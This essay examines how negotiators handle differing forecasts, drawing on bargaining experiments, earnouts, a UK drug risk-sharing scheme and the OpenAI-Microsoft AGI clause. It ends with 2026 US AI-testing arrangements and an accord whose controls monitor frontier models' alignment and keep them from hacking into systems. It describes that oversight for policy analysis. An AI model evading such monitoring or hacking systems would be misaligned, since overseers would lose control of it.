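Whether a contract passes the test of Gilboa and colleagues also depends on what the parties would have done without it. The litigants' contract, with its floor of 300 and ceiling of 658, passes if the alternative is an ordinary trial over 1,000. If both put the plaintiff's chance at 47%, the average payment is about the same either way and the contract is less risky, so both prefer it. The contract fails if the alternative is settling at 520, because it adds a gamble and two sets of legal fees. Similarly, a bet that gets the optimists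 to sign today instead of waiting for a deadline can be better for both than their real alternative, a costly delay, even under a single forecast. The bet looks spurious only when compared with a fixed split.

In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson later suggested that the test may be too narrow for people who can't put a single probability on an event. Even the original test requires little of negotiators. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a financial regulator that approves a large trade only if the parties can name one forecast under which all of them gain. The developer and its regulator could pass by naming 30%, and each could keep its own estimate.

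## What laboratory experiments found

Bargaining models predict that only some differences in forecasts block a deal. Researchers can rarely check this in real negotiations, because outsiders can't see the parties' forecasts. In a laboratory, experimenters can ask each side for its forecast before the talks start, and can sometimes change it. Most of these experiments study forecasts of the disagreement point, usually a judge's ruling.

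When people know what everything is worth, they mostly reach good deals. McAdams (1998), in a survey of experiments on law and economics, describes one by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer. Each pair of students had a table of payments, and a coin toss decided which student could choose the row that set what each would get. They could also agree to share the money. Of 24 pairs, 23 chose the row with the highest total. When students could see only their own payments but could talk about them, 19 of 20 pairs still did. Students more often failed to agree when they had to forecast what would happen without a deal.

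### The motorcycle case

In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the case file from a real accident in Texas. A car had hit a motorcycle, and the injured rider was suing the driver for $100,000. No witness saw the collision itself. The driver admitted to drinking earlier that day, and the rider may have been partly at fault.

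The experimenters paired the students and randomly made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages, and each knew the other had. They had half an hour to settle. If they failed, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and both would pay legal costs. The students didn't know that the award was $30,560. The defendant started with $10 and gave up $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement or award. Before the talks, each student privately wrote down what they thought the judge had awarded and what settlement they would consider fair.

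On average, plaintiffs forecast an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and the settlement they thought fair was $17,709 higher. Private information can't explain this, since both students had the same file. Different priors can't explain it either, because random assignment gave plaintiffs and defendants the same starting opinions on average. The gap came from reading the file as one side or the other. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that students recalled more of the arguments for their own side and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. Hanson thinks people with different priors must defend them by their origin, but that is hard to do for these forecasts, because assignment to the other side would have produced the opposite forecast.

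The wider the gap between a pair's forecasts, the longer they took to settle and the more likely they were to end the talks without a deal. Two other results fit the pretrial formula less well. The gap between the students' ideas of a fair settlement predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap between their forecasts did. Higher legal costs, which should widen the contract zone, made no significant difference to how often they settled. The students may have judged fairness by the merits of the case, without considering legal costs.

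This experiment could not show that the gap caused the failures. A stubborn student might both forecast a favorable award and refuse to compromise.

### Learning the role late

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, got around this problem by changing when students learned their role. The subjects were graduate students in business, law and public policy, and the case and the pay were the same. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, sets out the procedure. The talks had six rounds of five minutes. At the end of each round, both sides submitted a figure at the same time. If the defendant's offer was at least as high as the plaintiff's demand, they settled at the midpoint. If not, each paid $5,000 in legal fees and they went on to the next round. (All of these were experimental dollars, worth a hundredth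 of a cent each.)

One group learned their roles before reading the file. The other group read the file, wrote down their forecasts and their ideas of a fair settlement, and only then learned their roles. McAdams reports that 72% of pairs settled in the first group and 94% in the second. Plaintiffs' and defendants' judgments differed systematically only in the first group. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for the gap in the students' judgments, as one would expect if the timing affected settlement through that gap.

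A student's stubbornness can't explain this result, because the experimenters decided when each student learned their role. But the timing changed both the students' forecasts and their ideas of fairness, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two caused the impasses.

The researchers also suggest that giving the parties to a dispute more information about it can make settlement less likely, because each side interprets the information in its own favor. The result casts doubt on the common assumption that more information makes settlement easier.

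### Listing the weaknesses of one's own side

Real litigants know which side they are on from the start, so courts can't copy the 1995 procedure. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a procedure that a mediator could use. They gave the motorcycle case to 70 MBA students at the University of Chicago and 28 at the University of Pennsylvania, who earned points toward their grade in a negotiation class instead of cash. All of the students learned their roles before reading the case. About half then had to think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case and list them, without showing the list to the other side.

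| | Control group (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's forecast of the award minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of rounds, counting a failure as seven | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Only one of the 23 pairs that listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 others. The remaining gap of $4,676 between the two sides' forecasts was too small to distinguish from zero. The two students in each pair still made different forecasts, but the plaintiff's was now as likely to be lower as higher. The students had not exchanged forecasts, evidence or lists, and nobody had asked them to agree on a number. They had only become less sure of winning, which was enough for nearly all of them to settle.

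The size of the gap also mattered across both groups, with forecasts an average of $6,562 apart in pairs that settled and $41,800 apart in pairs that didn't. The pretrial formula helps explain why. Going all the way to the judge cost the two sides a combined $50,000 in fees, so a pair $41,800 apart started with a contract zone of only $8,200. After one failed round, settling could save only $40,000 in fees, and no fixed settlement could satisfy both sides. Each failed round made the next one harder because settling could not recover the fees already paid.

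The court case between the developer and the regulator has the same structure. The regulator would concede at most 9, and the developer needed at least 10. If the regulator's lawyers list the weaknesses in their case and lower their forecast of winning from 90% to 80%, the regulator will concede up to 16. This creates a contract zone from 10 to 16, even though the two forecasts are still 60 points apart.

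The same exercise would work against a deal if the parties applied it to the breach, because bringing their forecasts of the breach closer together shrinks the contract zone. The motorcycle experiments don't test this kind of disagreement, because the students disagreed only about what would happen without a deal.

Some of the effect may come from the instructions. As Stark and Milyavsky quote them, students who listed weaknesses also read that plaintiffs in earlier experiments had typically given figures $20,000 higher than defendants', and that pairs whose figures were far apart were much less likely to settle. They could have inferred from this how the experimenters expected them to behave. The instructions probably don't explain the whole result, because in an earlier experiment, telling students about the bias changed neither their forecasts nor their settlement rate. Those students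 expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side. The amounts were 50% larger, and half of the students received a shortened version of the instructions. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' forecasts of the award but not in their views of what was fair. If the same was true of the MBA students, impasse fell because their forecasts became less biased, which would help answer the question the 1995 experiment left open. This inference is weak because Stark and Milyavsky worded the fairness question differently and did not study the talks that followed.

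Whether the exercise works on professionals is less clear. Stark and Milyavsky report that researchers could not reproduce the effect when they tried to reduce overconfidence among practicing lawyers in real cases. The researchers suspected that people with more invested in the outcome are harder to influence. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate schoolteachers' contracts may have the bias too. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that links the bias to teachers' strikes in Pennsylvania.

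The stakes were also small. In the cash version, a student who went all the way to the judge lost $2.50 in fees. Larger rewards for accuracy may not reduce the bias much. Stark and Milyavsky mention an experiment in which students playing prosecutors and defense lawyers could earn €100 for accurately forecasting a court's ruling, and the bias persisted. But that experiment tested only whether money improves forecasts, so people who stand to lose a year's income in legal fees might still settle more readily than students do.

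### A random draw in place of the judge

Each side can read much of an ambiguous accident file in its own favor. In simpler experiments, chance decides what happens without a deal. McAdams describes one from 1990 in which Linda Stanley and Don Coursey let the color of a chip drawn from an urn decide the "trial". Pairs settled more often when they could first draw more chips to see what the urn contained. This is compatible with the warning about more information, because both sides see the same color on a chip but can interpret a witness statement differently.

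Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, examined how risk aversion can offset optimism, which the motorcycle experiments ignored. Suppose that failing to agree means an even chance of 100 or 200. A moderately risk-averse person would accept about 146 instead. If the same person is slightly optimistic and puts the chance of 200 at 54%, they will want about 150, the same as someone who is accurate and doesn't mind risk. An observer can't distinguish these two people by their demands alone, so Dickinson measured both risk attitudes and forecasts.

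In one experiment, 63 pairs of students bargained for 15 rounds over a number, X, that divided $2 between a buyer and a seller. Lower numbers favored the buyer, and 500 split the money equally. In five rounds, pairs that failed to agree got nothing. In the other ten, a computer settled disagreements by drawing X at random from a bell curve centered on 500, with a standard deviation of 30 in five rounds and 120 in the other five. The students first saw 100 sample draws and could earn $2 for forecasting the average correctly.

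| What happened without a deal | Buyers' average forecast of X | Sellers' average forecast of X | Rounds without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both got nothing | – | – | 18% |
| Random draw, narrow spread | 483 | 518 | 57.7% |
| Random draw, wide spread | 467 | 537 | 61% |

Both sides were optimistic on average, and the gap between their expectations was twice as wide when the draw was less predictable. Pairs with wider gaps were significantly more likely to fail to agree, while the students' attitudes to risk had no significant effect on how often pairs failed. Dickinson concludes that people who design dispute procedures should make outcomes more predictable. An older argument is that they should make outcomes less predictable, because uncertainty frightens people into settling.

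The effect of optimism was small, however. Dickinson estimated that each extra point of difference between the forecasts raised the chance of failure by 0.05 percentage points, so the average gap of 70 in the wide-spread rounds would add only about 3.5 percentage points. Most of the jump from 18% to around 60% occurred because failing to agree cost nothing on average in the rounds with a draw, whereas in the others it destroyed the whole $2. Dickinson measured the forecasts but didn't manipulate them, and errors in measuring them could make their effect look smaller than it is.

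The optimism may be partly an artifact of the ranges Dickinson suggested, which were 200 to 700 for buyers and 300 to 800 for sellers. Their forecasts may have drifted toward the middle of their own range. In a second experiment, 52 pairs of students divided $20. One student proposed a split, the responder stated which splits they would reject, and neither saw a lopsided range. Their forecasts of a random division averaged $10 and $10.32, so there was no optimism. Responders still rejected offers of $7.43 or less on average when a refusal led to a random division, compared with $6.09 or less when it left both with nothing. So people demand more when their fallback is better, even if they forecast it accurately.

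### Overconfidence about one's own contribution

People can also overestimate what they contribute to a deal. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, tested 190 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Lausanne. About half took an easy general knowledge quiz and the rest took a hard one. People tend to overrate their rank on an easy quiz, because they forget that it was easy for everyone else, and to underrate it on a hard one. In this experiment, those who took the easy quiz ranked themselves about two places too high in a group of 24, and those who took the hard quiz about a place and a half too low.

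The researchers then paired people at random. Pairs who had done well had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and the others had 20. Each person learned who had done better, but not by how much. Each pair had ten minutes to agree by exchanging offers on a computer, and got nothing if they failed.

After the easy quiz, 15% of pairs (7 of 47) failed to agree, compared with 4% (2 of 48) after the hard one. The difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.076 on a one-sided test). All seven were dividing 20 francs rather than 39, and they made up 28% of the overconfident pairs with the smaller sum. Pairs who had taken the easy quiz also disagreed more about what split was fair. On average, the shares that the two partners thought they deserved added up to 116% of the money, against 108% after the hard quiz.

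These failures can't come from an empty contract zone. Both people knew that they would get nothing without a deal, so any split that gave each of them something was better than none. Some of them preferred to lose the money rather than accept a share they thought unfair. This supports the suspicion from the 1993 experiment that ideas of fairness cause some of the failures to agree, and it means that a shared forecast of the disagreement point does not guarantee a deal. Thompson and Loewenstein's earlier experiment, reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), gives similar evidence. Students bargained under the threat of a strike that was costly to both sides, and each side's view of a fair outcome favored itself.

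### Whether negotiators write contingent terms

The experiments above allowed only fixed terms. In *It's a Bet!*, Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005) studied when negotiators with different expectations write a contingent agreement. They ran two experiments, a negotiation in which the parties could increase their joint gain and a study based on written scenarios. In both, they varied how much the negotiators cared about their relationship with the other side and how accountable they were for the result. When one of these concerns outweighed the other, negotiators were less likely to try to build on their differences and less likely to reach a contingent agreement.

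The result suggests that people don't always make a bet that would suit both sides. Negotiators who mainly want to keep the other side friendly may not want to draw attention to a disagreement. Others may mainly fear their boss and avoid a clause that could later look like a loss. A regulator's officials may avoid such clauses for a similar reason, since they must justify a deal to a minister or a court.

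Kray and colleagues studied what leads people to write contingent terms, not whether the chance to write them prevents impasse. The motorcycle case would be a good way to test that, because the judge had already ruled before the students negotiated. The rules allowed the students only to name a sum. If a pair had been able to agree in the first round to settle for whatever the judge had awarded, they would have avoided the legal fees. By their own forecasts, the two students in an average failed pair would have gained $50,000 between them, instead of the $8,200 that a fixed settlement offered, without either changing their mind about the award.

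## How real contracts handled different forecasts

Researchers who study real negotiations have to reconstruct the parties' forecasts from surveys, court files and settlement dates. Most of this research covers talks that failed or dragged on because the parties disagreed about what would happen without a deal. Companies and governments have also signed contracts while disagreeing about what the deal itself would bring, and most of their disputes came after signing.

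### Strikes, malpractice claims and arbitration

Teachers' unions and school boards usually argue about pay by citing salaries in other districts. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) asked union presidents and school board presidents across Pennsylvania which districts they considered comparable to their own. The districts on the unions' lists paid teachers an average of $27,633, and those on the boards' lists paid $26,922. The $711 difference was more than half a typical annual raise at the time.

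About 8% of teacher negotiations in the state had ended in a strike since 1971. The researchers estimated that a strike was about 49% more likely when the districts on the union's list paid $1,000 more than those on the board's list, compared with when the two lists paid the same. This is equivalent to a rise from 8% to about 12%. The link may not be causal, since a union president who expects a fight has a reason to list better-paid districts. The lists also reflect what each side thought was fair, not what it thought a strike would achieve, so they resemble the fairness judgments in the motorcycle experiments more than the forecasts in the pretrial formula.

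Watanabe's 2006 study of malpractice claims in Florida estimated a 66-point gap between the two sides' initial forecasts of the verdict. By the pretrial formula, a gap that large rules out a settlement on the first day unless a trial would cost them about two-thirds of the sum at stake. Most claims still settled before a verdict, but only after a long delay.

Labor arbitration is harder to explain by optimism. More disputes settle when the arbitrator has to choose one side's last offer (final-offer arbitration) than when the arbitrator can set any wage (conventional arbitration). *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Farber and Bazerman, 1989) uses estimates of how arbitrators decide to calculate how wide the contract zone would be for a union and an employer with the same forecast. The zone was wider under conventional arbitration, so the two sides could be more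 optimistic there and still settle. If optimism alone prevented settlement, more disputes should have settled under conventional arbitration, but fewer did.

The test assumes that the two sides are equally optimistic under both rules. But writing a final offer may make a party think about how its case looks to an outsider, much as listing weaknesses did for the MBA students. If so, optimism would be lower under final-offer arbitration and could still explain the difference. If not, the difference must have another cause, such as private information or hard bargaining.

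### Earnouts in company sales

In many company sales, the seller expects more from the business than the buyer does. An earnout makes part of the price depend on results after the sale, such as revenue over the next two years.

Suppose a company is worth 110 to its owner if a new product succeeds and 90 if it fails, and worth 4 more to a buyer in either case. The owner thinks the chance of success is 70% and therefore wants at least 104. The buyer thinks it is 20% and therefore will pay at most 98. No fixed price suits both. But if the buyer pays 92 at closing and another 20 if the product succeeds, each side gains 2 whether or not the product succeeds.

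This is the opposite of the side bet between the developer and the regulator. A fixed-price sale would be a bet on the product, because the buyer would take on all the risk. The earnout returns that risk to the seller, who is more hopeful about the product. It also protects the buyer from anything the seller knows and hasn't disclosed, since the buyer gains 2 even if the seller knew the product would fail.

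Earnouts have become more common. SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents shareholders after company sales, found them in 24% of the 2025 private-company sales it studied outside the life sciences, up from 17% in 2014–2022 (*M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends*, 2026). They appeared in 30% of deals worth $50 million or less and 6% of those worth more than $750 million. Among sales of biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, whose value may depend on a single drug trial, 78% had earnouts. S&P Global (2025) reported that private equity and venture capital exits with an earnout totaled $51.32 billion by the autumn of 2025, more than in any full year since at least 2018.

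Sellers collect much less than the maximum earnout. SRS Acquiom examined 100 deals outside the life sciences that closed between 2021 and mid-2024. Buyers had paid some of the earnout in 59% of them, but sellers had received only 21% of the maximum, which SRS Acquiom's *M&A Undisclosed Liability Claims and Earnout Achievement* (2025) gives as $3.6 billion. Where buyers paid anything, they paid about half the maximum. In 128 biotechnology and pharmaceutical deals, buyers had paid 19% of the $38.4 billion in milestone payments due by mid-2025.

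These figures seem to support the buyers' forecasts, but they are weak evidence that sellers were too optimistic. A seller may agree to a high maximum payment without expecting to reach it, and some payments outside the life sciences may still come due. The buyer also runs the company after the sale, so it influences the result that determines the payment.

In the example, the buyer gains 2 whether or not the product succeeds, because the seller gets the whole 20 that success adds. Spending even 1 on promoting the product would leave the buyer worse off. Sellers therefore ask for a clause on how hard the buyer must try, often "commercially reasonable efforts", and SRS Acquiom notes that several recent Delaware court cases have drawn attention to these clauses. Buyer and seller can sign without agreeing on how the business will do, but they need to agree on a measure of its performance, a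 period, a set of accounting rules and a standard of effort.

Figures on how often earnouts end in dispute are scarcer. Mondaq's *Earnout Burnout* reports a large number of disputes in recent years, particularly over how to value the company's performance. Capital Riesgo's *Data, Realities, and Practical Advice on Earnouts in M&A Transactions*, citing SRS Acquiom's 2024 data, reports that to avoid a dispute or arbitration, the parties renegotiated 17% of the earnouts that paid something. That is about 10% of all earnouts in the sample, but the count excludes the 41% that paid nothing, where sellers had the most reason to complain.

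Kimberly Petillo-Décossard, who co-heads the mergers practice at the law firm White & Case, told S&P Global that earnouts can delay disputes over valuation but rarely resolve them. She has a point about deals that leave the performance measure vague. But a deal lawyer probably hears more about the earnouts that go wrong, and some of these buyers and sellers would not have reached a deal without one.

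### The multiple sclerosis scheme

Multiple sclerosis is a disease of the nervous system that disables people over decades. In the 1990s, trials lasting two or three years showed that four injected drugs (three versions of interferon beta, and glatiramer acetate) cut relapses by about 30%. The trials were too short to show whether the drugs also slowed long-term disability. In January 2002 the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service on whether treatments are worth their cost, concluded that the drugs were too expensive for their likely benefit. Manufacturers, patients' groups and doctors objected.

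The Department of Health's *Cost Effective Provision of Disease Modifying Therapies for People with Multiple Sclerosis* (2002) sets out the compromise. The health service would supply the drugs to all eligible patients, monitor a large group of them for ten years, and pay less for any drug that fell short of its target. It aimed to pay no more than £36,000 for each quality-adjusted life year, a unit that counts a year in full health as one and a year with a disability as less. According to the Department of Health's *Equality Impact Screening Assessment*, the scheme began with a price cut for three of the four products.

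The officials took NICE's judgments as given and calculated the targets with a model that researchers in Sheffield had built for NICE. The manufacturers joined on the understanding that taking part did not mean they accepted the model, so each company could still believe its drug was worth more than the model implied. Both sides needed the model only to calculate payments.

They also had to agree on how to measure a shortfall. Every year, doctors would score each patient's disability on a standard scale from 0 to 10, and analysts would convert the scores into lost quality of life. Suppose untreated patients would lose 10 points of quality of life and the target for patients on the drug is a loss of 7. If treated patients lose 8, the drug has saved 2 points instead of 3, a shortfall of a third. The scheme allowed a shortfall of up to 20% at the first review, after two years, and up to 10%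 at each later one. If the shortfall was larger, the price would fall by enough to bring the cost back to £36,000 per quality-adjusted life year until the next review.

A drug that beat its target would not normally earn a higher price, but a company with evidence that NICE had not seen or had not accepted could ask for a higher target based on that evidence. The health service would pay the lower price at first and raise it only if patients did well enough, so a company that trusted its own data could risk money on it.

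An adjudication group with an independent chair would decide on price changes, and the companies agreed in advance to accept its decisions. A company that refused would have to leave the scheme and immediately repay whatever it owed for past shortfalls. But if the group could not settle how the scheme's principles applied, the Department of Health, itself a party to the contract, would make the final decision after consulting the companies.

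The monitoring worked fairly well at first. *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) reports that 70 centers enrolled 5,560 patients, and that 88% of those in the study for at least a year had an annual review on record. But the patients' scores were noisy. They worsened by only about 0.1 points a year on average, and 913 patients had improved while 1,195 had worsened.

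Choosing a comparison group was harder. Many patients and doctors would not have accepted a trial that left some people untreated, and the companies refused to let the researchers assign patients to the different drugs at random. The scheme therefore compared its patients with about 1,000 people in Ontario whom doctors had followed for an average of 25 years, and the parties signed before they had finished checking those records. The price thus depended partly on how the treated patients would have fared without the drugs, which nobody could observe.

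Recruitment continued until 2005, past the target date of November 2003. *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (Boggild, Palace and colleagues, 2009) reported the first results. Treated patients had deteriorated more than the untreated comparison group, a shortfall of 113% against the target, where 100% would mean that the drugs did nothing. Different ways of handling the data gave results from a 156% shortfall to 72% better than the target. Boggild and colleagues judged it too early to draw conclusions about value for money.

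The health service did not reduce the prices. According to Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5*, the responsible committee called it "premature at this stage to reach any decision about re-pricing the drugs". The article treats this as a breach of the scheme's own rules and quotes the health economist James Raftery's estimate that the scheme cost £50 million a year, and perhaps twice that. It also complains that most of the people running the scheme had an interest in its success. The MS Trust, a charity that helped run it, had campaigned for the drugs and appealed against NICE's verdict, while the local bodies that paid for them had no seat on the scientific advisory group.

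McCabe, Chilcott and colleagues (2010), in *Continuing the multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme is unjustified*, challenged the reasons for leaving the prices unchanged. Several of them had worked on the early monitoring with Pickin, so they were not detached observers. That Sheffield-led team did not bid to continue when the organizers put the work out to tender again, because it objected to the proposed terms on data access and the right to publish. Neil Scolding, a neurologist who defended the scheme, argued that nobody should take the results seriously because the study had no randomization, used a historical comparison group and relied on a poor measure of disability. These criticisms are fair, but the parties knew about all three features when they signed.

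The analysts later found that the disability scores in the Ontario records had been smoothed, which made the records unsuitable for the comparison. They switched to records of 978 untreated patients in British Columbia and added a second statistical model. By the sixth year, the drugs appeared on course to meet the £36,000 target.

Palace, Duddy and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis*, reported the final results for 4,862 patients. Over ten years, the estimated reduction in the worsening of disability was 28% in one model and 7% in the other, or 24% when the second model allowed the rate of worsening to change over time. The estimated reduction in lost quality of life was 23% or 24% in both. Treated patients took an estimated 12.5 years to need a stick to walk 100 meters, compared with 8.4 years for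 untreated patients.

| Years since treatment began | Reduction in worsening disability, patients with the relapsing form |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 31% |

The two-year figure reversed the one from 2009, when the drugs had looked worse than no treatment over the same period. The analysts had changed the comparison group, the model and some rules for handling data, so no single change explains the whole reversal. Still, if the committee had cut prices in 2009, as the terms seemed to require, it would have relied on a faulty comparison. The committee seems to have been right to distrust the 2009 figure, though the critics also seem to be right that it did not apply the contract.

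The table also shows that the benefit faded, so even an accurate measurement after two years would have overstated the drugs' benefit over ten years. Palace and colleagues warn that the effect may not justify the price in countries where the drugs cost more.

The companies and the health service never had to agree on how well the drugs worked, and patients got them for years while the question was open. But the two sides had only postponed part of their disagreement. They still needed a comparison group they both accepted and a committee willing to act on an unwelcome result, and in 2009 they had neither. Pickin and colleagues think such schemes are worth repeating, provided the researchers are also independent of the parties.

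### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which planned to license some of its technology to pay for computing power. OpenAI limited the offer to "pre-AGI" technologies. Its charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the resulting clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

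If Microsoft thought AGI was far off and OpenAI thought it was near, the clause could suit both, much as the approval bonus suited the firm and the inventor. But the odds each company put on AGI are not public. The clause may have been mainly a way for OpenAI, whose stated mission was to benefit all of humanity, to keep its most powerful systems out of a commercial licence, rather than a bet on when AGI would arrive.

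In either case, the two companies needed to agree on what would count as AGI. The charter's definition leaves much open to dispute, including which work is economically valuable and how many tasks make up "most" of it. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI more concretely. OpenAI would have achieved it once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

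Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but the definition reported for Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement refers to the ability to earn profits, not to profits already earned. Someone would have had to predict what a system could earn to say whether the event had occurred. A buyer and seller with an earnout can disagree about next year's revenue because they will both see it later. Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to settle a disagreement about future profits before seeing those profits.

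OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI, a decision it would make itself. As a remedy, the new agreement that the companies signed in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

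The new agreement also reduced what depended on the panel's verdict, and a third set of terms in April 2026 removed it altogether.

| Terms | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | It would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to the expert panel | It would lose its exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of revenue, but keep its licence to models and products through 2032 |
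| From April 2026 | No one needs to decide | Nothing |

The October agreement also set computing-power thresholds for Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration of AGI. The two companies could check these thresholds by counting chip-hours, without agreeing on what AGI was.

The panel's role lasted six months. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI would keep sharing the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

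No declaration of AGI seems to have caused the change. The immediate dispute was over who could sell OpenAI's products. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted that it might challenge their arrangement but did not go to court. Under the April terms, OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. The clause's history therefore shows only how long the two companies wanted so much money to depend on a finding of AGI, not whether an expert panel could have certified it.

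Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the disputed event, the arrival of AGI, with calendar dates and a cap. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder, and in October 2025 it valued its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. The shares rise in value if OpenAI's technology becomes very profitable, so Microsoft can benefit without either company having to define that result. Shares do not limit who may use the technology, though. The original clause would have ended Microsoft's rights when AGI arrived, but since October 2025 its licence has covered models developed after AGI, with what the companies call "appropriate safety guardrails".

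## What developers and governments are negotiating about compute

The developer in the running example bargains over access to its compute records. No American developer has publicly made such a deal. The agreements that developers reached with the US government in 2026 cover tests of their models and audits of their safety controls, and compute does not appear in the published terms. A few laws have rules based on how much computing power goes into a single model or how much a foreign customer rents. Researchers' method for checking what a company does with all of its compute is only a proposal.

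### Early access to models

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI evaluates models before public release, assesses them afterward and does related research. Developers frequently give it versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model is capable of. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

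The Center serves as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice. It is not a regulator and cannot demand a model or fine a company, and the announcement lists no penalty for a developer that stops cooperating. Testing a finished model also reveals little about compute. The Center may learn that a model can find software vulnerabilities without learning how many chip-hours went into training it or what the developer's other chips were doing at the time.

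President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks later, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order protects the developer's intellectual property during that time and explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It sets no penalty for staying out, and it does not cover compute.

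Whether a model is "covered" depends on its skill at cyberattacks and cyberdefense, which agencies assess with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". This arrangement is unusual because the government both runs the test and chooses how much of the result to show developers.

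The framework is also secret. The White House finalized it in August, at about the time it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). It still had not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep the test questions classified but publish a compute or capability threshold, so developers could tell whether the government would review them.

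How voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to a company that declines. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which in effect took them off the market. Fortune's *Baffling* (2026) reports that officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing", which seems a fair description of the incentives, even though the order disclaims licensing. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model has to predict how the government would respond to a refusal, and after June few would assume that refusing carries no risk.

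### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The broadest agreement of the year is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with six executives: the heads of Anthropic (Amodei), the chipmaker Nvidia (Huang), xAI (Musk), Google (Pichai) and Meta (Zuckerberg), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

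The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't;
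- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

So an outsider does get access to the company, but only to check whether the safety controls work as intended. The four layers don't include checks on how much compute a company uses or for what purpose, and the reports go to the company's own board. An auditor could find every control working properly at a company that had doubled its spending on capability research.

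Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump described the commitments as "morally binding". The signers accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the steps into law, and Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start".

At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make some breaches easy to see, such as a company not having an auditor on 1 January, but there is still no stated penalty for missing them.

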